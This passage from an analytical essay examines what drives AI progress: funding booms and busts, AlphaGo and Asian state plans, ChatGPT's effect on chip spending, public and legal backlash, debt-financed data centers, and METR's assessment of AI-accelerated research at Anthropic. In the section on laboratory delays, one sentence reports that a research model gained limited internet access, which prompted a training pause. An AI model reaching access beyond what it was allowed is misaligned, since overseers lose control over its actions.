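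Money came back in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from specialists. Companies bought special computers to run them, and Japan began a ten-year national project to build machines that could reason. The rules turned out expensive to maintain, and ordinary workstations became good enough to replace the special computers, whose market collapsed in 1987. The American military's research agency cut its AI budget around the same time. Japan's project ended in 1992 after spending about $850 million without solving its central technical problems.

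In both cases, funding fell after disappointing results. That supports the second premise, but it also means that funding followed capability. Japan's project is evidence against the third premise in its simple form, because generous funding achieved little when researchers lacked the right methods and enough computing power. Meanwhile, small groups worked out much of what later succeeded. Researchers popularised the standard method for training networks with several layers in 1986, and published the LSTM in 1997, when neural networks were unfashionable. Demand for video games, rather than public interest in AI, paid for the development of the gaming cards used to train AlexNet.

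### AlphaGo and the Asian governments

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. South Korea's response is the clearest case of attention bringing money. Just after the match, the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on AI by 2020, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. Six large companies, including Samsung, joined a new research center and planned to contribute about 3 billion won each. The economist Park Dae-keun later told the NZ Herald that officials had given investing in AI little attention before the match, but that it had since become a popular government catchphrase.

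The sums were small, however, at less than $200 million a year, and South Korea has not become a leading centre of AI investment. In 2025 private investors put $1.8 billion into its AI companies and $286 billion into American ones, according to Stanford HAI.

China's case is more famous but more doubtful. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, calls AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 the country's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending more on science. On 20 July 2017, China's State Council issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017).

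The match against Ke Jie cannot have prompted the plan. Eight weeks is too short to prepare such a document, and preparations had begun much earlier. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that an expert committee for a national AI strategy up to 2030 held its founding meeting on 1 September 2016, almost nine months before Ke Jie played.

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol could have led the Chinese government to give AI higher priority. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on China's AI plan called the match the Sputnik moment and said it made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. AI was missing from a list of 15 national technology megaprojects published in July 2016, but the government added it in February 2017.

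But Ding also calls it a myth that China's AI planning started with the 2017 plan. The government had launched its related "Internet Plus" initiative in 2015. It published a robotics plan in April 2016, a few weeks after the Lee Sedol match, so officials must have drafted most of it beforehand. Companies had moved earlier still. A former Baidu employee, writing for the World Economic Forum (2025), recalls that the search company's co-founder was personally committed to AI from about 2013 to 2016.

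The plan also had bureaucratic motives. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) places it in China's tradition of central planning and attributes it largely to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. Ding adds that Chinese planners watched American AI strategy closely, and the White House had published its own reports on AI in October 2016.

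AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority in Beijing and may have brought the plan forward by some months. Officials' attention mattered here, rather than the public's. The authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, as Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) notes, so they were probably not trying to build public enthusiasm.

Private money also moved quickly. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The plan appeared only in the second half of 2017 and could draw on a system of state venture funds that dated from 2005, so it cannot explain the whole rise.

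The plan in turn helped AI companies win political support in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017 and describes how technology companies then used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation.

### ChatGPT as a test of attention

ChatGPT comes close to a natural experiment because public attention rose enormously while capability hardly changed. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, but the underlying model had finished training early that year, and programmers could already pay to use similar ones. ChatGPT put the model in a free, simple chat window. It had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023. By contrast, GPT-3 was a large advance in capability in 2020, but the public barely noticed it.

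The financial figures are harder to interpret. All amounts in this table are in billions of dollars, and Nvidia's figures are for its financial years, each of which starts about a month after the calendar year.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | 361 | 253 | 201 | 253 | 582 |
| Of which private investment | 145 | 113 | 104 | 151 | 345 |
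| Nvidia's data-center revenue | | 15 | 48 | 115 | 131 (nine months) |

Corporate investment in AI fell by a fifth in the year after ChatGPT's release, while Nvidia's data-center revenue more than tripled. The investment figures come from Stanford HAI and the revenue figures from Epoch AI.

This was partly because acquisitions, which mostly change who owns a company, fell by a third in 2023 after interest rates had risen. Funding also moved towards generative AI, which attracted $25 billion in private investment in 2023, nearly eight times as much as the year before, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's index. The largest buyers of chips were hyperscalers, which paid out of their own profits. These purchases do not count as investment in AI companies, so the usual investment totals exclude much of the spending that public attention prompted.

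Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits ChatGPT's launch with starting the boom in AI chips. The timing supports this, though GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Nvidia's H100 became widely available around the same time. GPT-4 was a real advance and would have impressed companies even without a famous chatbot.

ChatGPT's effect on the supply of people is less clear. Most of the millions who enrolled in online courses on generative AI got no further than an introduction. The numbers of new AI doctorates and related master's degrees rose between 2022 and 2024, but a doctorate takes about five years, so nearly everyone who finished one had started before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT could have influenced some of the master's students, whose courses last only one or two years. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to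 the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, when public attention was higher than ever.

### A trend that began before ChatGPT

Frontier training compute was already growing very fast before the public noticed, which is the strongest objection to the attention argument. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI found growth of about fourfold a year for notable models between 2010 and 2022. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the largest model of its time, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so money attracted by ChatGPT's fame did not fund that training.

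The investments behind those earlier models came from people who followed the research closely, so public attention did not start the growth in training compute. Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company in 2013, soon after AlexNet, and DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

It could still have accelerated the growth slightly without a visible change in the data. If the rate had risen from fourfold to fivefold a year when ChatGPT came out, the largest training runs three years later would have been only about twice as large as on the old trend. Estimates for individual models can be wrong by more than that.

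Attention probably mattered more in keeping the growth going. Stanford HAI shows OpenAI's spending on compute rising from about $0.4 billion in 2022 to $16.3 billion in 2025, or about 3.4-fold a year. A research company with no popular product might have persuaded Microsoft to pay for one or two more increases of that size, but three in a row would have been much harder. If spending on frontier training had only doubled each year, instead of growing 3.5-fold, training compute would have grown about threefold a year, and three years of actual growth would have taken four and a half.

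The estimate of a year and a half's delay assumes that no other product would have attracted the public, which is unlikely. Google had been testing its own conversational model since 2021, and Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. Without ChatGPT, some other chatbot would probably have started the boom within a year.

One can also estimate the effect of the 2023 jump alone. If chip sales had grown 2.5-fold that year, the rate since then, instead of sixfold, all later sales would have been 2.4 times smaller. The supply of chips would have been almost a year behind. If the largest training runs had shrunk in the same proportion, they would have come about six months later than they did.

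Even six months may be too much, because most of the new chips did not go to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Other companies used the rest to run open-weight models, generate images and video, and choose posts and advertisements for social media. A large part of the boom therefore expanded the use of AI without improving the best models. Frontier developers' computing power could keep growing faster than the world's total because their share was small. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025.

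### Publicity, revenue and the fear of falling behind

Many people in the industry would say that investors follow revenue and largely ignore publicity. Todd considers revenue the hardest measure of AI to game, because customers have to spend their own money, and notes that it pays for more compute. By Todd's count, the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

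A comparison between companies supports the view that fame does not decide where the money goes. OpenAI has the most famous product in the field, yet its revenue grew three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's grew tenfold. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Epoch AI links the surge in demand in that period to coding and agents, which interest businesses more than the general public.

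However, Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* shows that the capital spending of the five hyperscalers has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. The comparison uses the revenue of whole companies, including online shopping and advertising, so it cannot show whether AI is profitable. It does show that these companies are building for customers they expect to have later.

They may also be building out of fear. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has said that the risk of underinvesting is "dramatically greater" for his company than the risk of overinvesting, Silicon Canals reports. A company that builds too little might lose its whole business to a rival, which is worse than losing money by building too much. When several companies reason this way, they all spend more than demand so far justifies. The decisions of a few executives matter a great deal because the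 five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Attention and revenue both help explain the spending on AI after 2022. Executives saw from ChatGPT's sudden popularity that a mass market existed, and they committed money before most of the revenue arrived. By 2026 the leading companies had large revenues, so further publicity probably made less difference to what they could spend.

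### Attention as a brake

People can pay attention to AI without liking it. In the global survey that Lynch summarises, the share of people who were optimistic about AI's benefits rose from 52% to 59%, but 52% said AI made them nervous. Americans were warier than most, and only a third expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 40% worldwide.

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by the Business Standard in October. Over two years the programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. News reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. This is plausible, because Stanford HAI finds that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly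 20% since 2024. Visa policy may explain part of the drop in graduate students, many of whom come from abroad. The effect on frontier models will be slow, since students who chose another subject in 2026 would not have graduated until about 2030.

In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to the Claims Journal, the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Some critics had dismissed such warnings as marketing, but the plaintiffs are now using them as evidence against the companies. Chatbot subscribers had already sued in September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Neither suit had stopped any training by early December.

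Local opposition to data centers has a more direct effect, because it can keep chips from being switched on. AI data centers now have a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State needs at peak demand. Neighbors object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Companies can often move a blocked project elsewhere, but construction takes about two years, so changing sites can add many months.

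The laboratories have announced delays of their own. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. On 30 November Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Public concern may have made such announcements easier, but the stated reasons were technical, so they are weak evidence that attention slows AI. The delays are also short, and the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, calculated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

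### Borrowed money

A loss of confidence among lenders could slow AI much more than any of this. The largest cloud companies could at first pay for data centers out of their profits, but by May 2026 capital spending took up most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. If this spending stays on trend, it will reach $770 billion in 2026. Reuters reported in November that the companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, about two fifths of that sum.

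That report covered a warning from the Bank of England that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. This makes demand look stronger than it is and spreads losses if one company fails. The Bank also said that share prices were still stretched on some measures after recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

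According to S&P Global, such a cycle turns when companies stop building because the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, lasts five years and earns $2.8 billion a year after running costs. It loses $2 billion of its value each year. At 6% interest, the loan costs another $0.6 billion in the first year, which leaves a profit of $0.2 billion. At 9%, the interest is $0.9 billion and the data center loses $0.1 billion, so higher interest rates can make the project unprofitable even if nothing about AI changes.

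The companies started with plenty of cash. In 2021, S&P 500 firms held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, though they have since been drawing down that cash. The risk is also concentrated. S&P Global reports that analysts expect the same five hyperscalers to account for 52% of the index's capex by 2028, up from 13% in 2020.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. After several years of sales rising 2.5-fold a year, one more year of sales at the same level would still increase the world's stock of AI compute by about 60%, compared with 150% if the present trend continued. The increase would be larger if chips kept improving, and smaller if buyers cut their orders, as they did when the market for expert systems collapsed.

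## AI systems doing AI research

Since about 2025, AI systems have done a growing share of the work of improving AI. This speeds up progress because it adds research labour without adding people. A company needs years to find and train more researchers, but once it has a model that can write and test code, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Better models also help more with building the next ones.

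AI labour changes how much it matters to have many human contributors. In the earlier example, ten people searching independently take six months on average to find an idea, and an eleventh brings the discovery forward by about 17 days. If AI makes the ten work ten times as fast, they take about 18 days. An eleventh person without AI then saves about four hours, and one with the same AI saves less than two days. Outsiders can pay to use public models, but the laboratories have stronger unreleased ones and far more chips to run them on. The example leaves out the computing power needed to test ideas, and a shortage of it may slow the laboratories too.

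### What the systems do in a laboratory

The fullest public account of AI systems doing AI research is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

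Claude also diagnoses technical faults. After a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

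Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3-fold, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain on a real training run is unlikely.

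In another test, agents had to propose their own experiments on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

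Choosing what to do next is still harder for Claude. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude can often improve on a person's mistakes, but it does not yet have the judgement of a good researcher.

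### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These examples don't show how much faster AI progress has become as a result. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

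METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

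The data include models that Anthropic had not released, dated by when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz points out that these internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, as someone looking only at public models could. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast and mean that 1.9 is an overestimate. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would not make 1.9 an overestimate. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, so part of the increase may have been a recovery.

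METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's turn to large-scale reinforcement learning may have been one of them. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI.

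These estimates give a rough idea of how much slower progress would have been without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast. The past year's progress would have taken 20 months, eight months longer than it did. Using the lower estimate, that progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, the delay is under four months. Both delays are upper limits, because AI's share was smaller at the start of the year. They also apply to only one company and to a period too recent to explain most of the progress since 2012.

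Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and information about bottlenecks. Anthropic also had an interest in how the findings looked, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). However, METR kept control of its conclusions and published some that were awkward for the company.

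One of these concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI-driven research, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the public version of the report, in which Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version, where one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and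 concludes from METR's assessment that the company had already met it. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra roughly estimates this speedup.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, and AI systems that do research mainly speed up the growth of efficiency. Suppose both factors have been growing fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling that pace means four units a year. Training compute still contributes one, so efficiency has to contribute three, which is three times its previous rate. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's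 share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which economists express with a Cobb–Douglas function:

*R* = √(*L* × *K*)

*R* is the rate of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is the compute used for experiments, each measured relative to what it would have been without the speedup. If *K* stays at 1, *L* must equal *R* squared, so making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour.

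The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, and each further one takes more work. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the work required is about ten times what the staff could do alone, so each researcher, with AI's help, does about ten days' work in a day. Hiring nine more people for each researcher would achieve less, because large teams lose time to coordination.

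The result depends heavily on how much progress has sped up. The table repeats the calculation without the last step, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year. The columns show different rates of software progress before the speedup, since estimates vary widely.

| Overall pace compared with before | Labour needed if software progress was 3-fold a year | If it was 5-fold | If it was 10-fold |
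|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 3.9 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 times | 12 times | 9 times | 7 times |
| 3 times | 35 times | 25 times | 19 times |

METR would not have been surprised by any pace between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, so its evidence is compatible with a labour gain anywhere from less than threefold to more than thirtyfold.

### What the staff report

In October 2026 Anthropic's employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this is close to the derived figure of ten. But the 12 is an average from informal Slack polls, which people answered by clicking an emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The derived figure could also easily be several times too high or too low, so the match may be a coincidence.

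It is also hard to become 12 times as fast at a whole job. Activities that AI does not speed up take as long as before, so together they could fill at most a twelfth of the original working time, or three hours and 20 minutes of a 40-hour week. Meetings, reading results and deciding what to try next would have to fit into that time unless AI sped them up too. The employees may have been thinking mainly of tasks they now hand to Claude.

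An earlier, more formal survey had similar problems. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview made work only about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast in research engineering. In Cotra's model with equal growth in compute and efficiency, a 1.55-fold gain in labour speeds up overall progress by only 12%. METR's later finding was well above Greenblatt's forecast that progress would speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

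A METR experiment gives reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust it. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helped these developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, so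 nobody could tell how long each task had taken. Becker and colleagues think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they have only very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys could be designed better than Anthropic's have been. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, which can differ a great deal. An engineer who finishes four times as many tasks has not produced four times the value if most of the extra tasks were not worth doing before AI reduced the effort they took. METR still warns that people find it difficult to answer such questions accurately.

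Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case in which researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and need the two in fixed proportion. If AI made coding instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, which would at most double their output of both. The actual rise in code was eightfold, so either researchers can use extra code in place of other work, or much of it adds little. For instance, they can replace some other work by building and testing several ideas instead of thinking longer about which one to build, but counting lines of code doesn't measure how much this helps.

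### Whether a shortage of compute will limit the speedup

AI can write a hundred experiments as easily as ten, but each one has to run on chips. If a laboratory's chips can run only ten experiments a week, the other ninety have to wait, and AI helps only by choosing better experiments. On this view, the available computing power will soon limit how fast AI progresses. One reason to think so is that developers need large runs to test whether an improvement works at full size.

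Those who expect the speedup to continue reply that researchers can partly replace compute with labour. They can test an idea on a smaller model, catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and make the code more efficient. Brinsa cites an Anthropic researcher who told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two of programming, and that with AI they now test far more. For that researcher, labour had been scarcer than compute. But if everyone tests more ideas, demand for chips grows, and compute can become the main limit.

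In economic terms, the two sides disagree about how easily labour can substitute for compute. Cotra's formula allows unlimited gains from labour, although each further gain takes more of it. A more pessimistic formula is

*R* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

If *K* stays at 1, *R* cannot exceed 2, however much labour AI supplies. The table compares the two formulas with experiment compute held at its old trend. The overall pace is again calculated on the assumption that training compute and efficiency had contributed equally.

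| Research labour | Software progress, Cotra's formula | Overall pace | Software progress, pessimistic formula | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |

With ten times the labour, the two formulas give overall speeds of 2.1 and 1.4, close to the figures METR obtained from Anthropic's models alone and from all developers' models. The benchmark evidence is therefore not yet enough to choose between the formulas. Another tenfold increase in labour would more than double the pace under Cotra's formula but barely change it under the other.

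If the true figure is 2, the pessimistic formula has already failed, because it allows at most 1.5. But this holds only if experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did not. A company whose researchers can suddenly run more experiments has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR's finding that training compute did not speed up does not rule this out, because that measure excludes the many experiments run beforehand.

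Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *L* is labour and *K* is experiment compute. Tripling software progress with labour alone takes 7.4 times as much labour. If experiment compute also triples, labour only needs to triple. On a logarithmic scale, labour then supplies 55% of the gain, and AI supplies less than that if some of the extra labour came from hiring. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

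Whether this lowers AI's importance as a cause depends on why Anthropic used more chips for research. If the reason was that AI had made experiments easy to write, Anthropic would have bought fewer chips without AI, so by the counterfactual test AI caused part of the increase in compute too. If growing revenue would have paid for the chips anyway, Tadepalli's lower share is more accurate. The practical consequences also differ, because a government that limited compute for experiments would slow the research only if labour could not easily replace that compute.

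AI agents that write or analyse experiments run on chips that could otherwise run those experiments, train models or serve customers. A shortage of chips would therefore limit both inputs in these formulas, labour and compute.

### How strong the feedback is

The dispute matters most for predicting future progress. Suppose ideas become harder to find, so that keeping up the faster pace takes 50% more research labour each year than hiring supplies. If a year's progress makes AI good enough to add at least that much, the pace holds or rises. If better AI adds only 20%, progress slows again. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating compounding gains leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The extrapolation holds only if compute, data and good ideas all keep up with the extra labour.

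*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In July, two economists at METR had reached a similar view using simple models of how AI progress feeds back on itself. Their note (METR, 2026) lists possible reasons a speedup might fade, including shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, and skills that help only with AI research. The economists found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

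Anthropic has already met bottlenecks. Favaro and Clark report that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer helps with the code. In a test on past claude.ai incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Deciding which projects should get computing power is harder to automate, because Claude rarely improves on a good researcher's choice.

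Better data could settle much of the argument about compute. The most useful data would be quarterly figures on how many chips a laboratory devotes to experiments, how long experiments wait for chips, and how fast the laboratory's methods improve. If software progress kept accelerating while experiment compute stayed on trend, labour would have to be replacing compute. The split of a laboratory's research spending between labour and compute would also be informative. As AI makes labour cheaper, that split should stay about the same under Cotra's formula but shift towards compute under the pessimistic one. The cleanest test would be for a laboratory to randomly assign some teams more chips and others a stronger model, then compare their results. Anthropic showed METR some of the relevant figures, but removed them from the published assessment.
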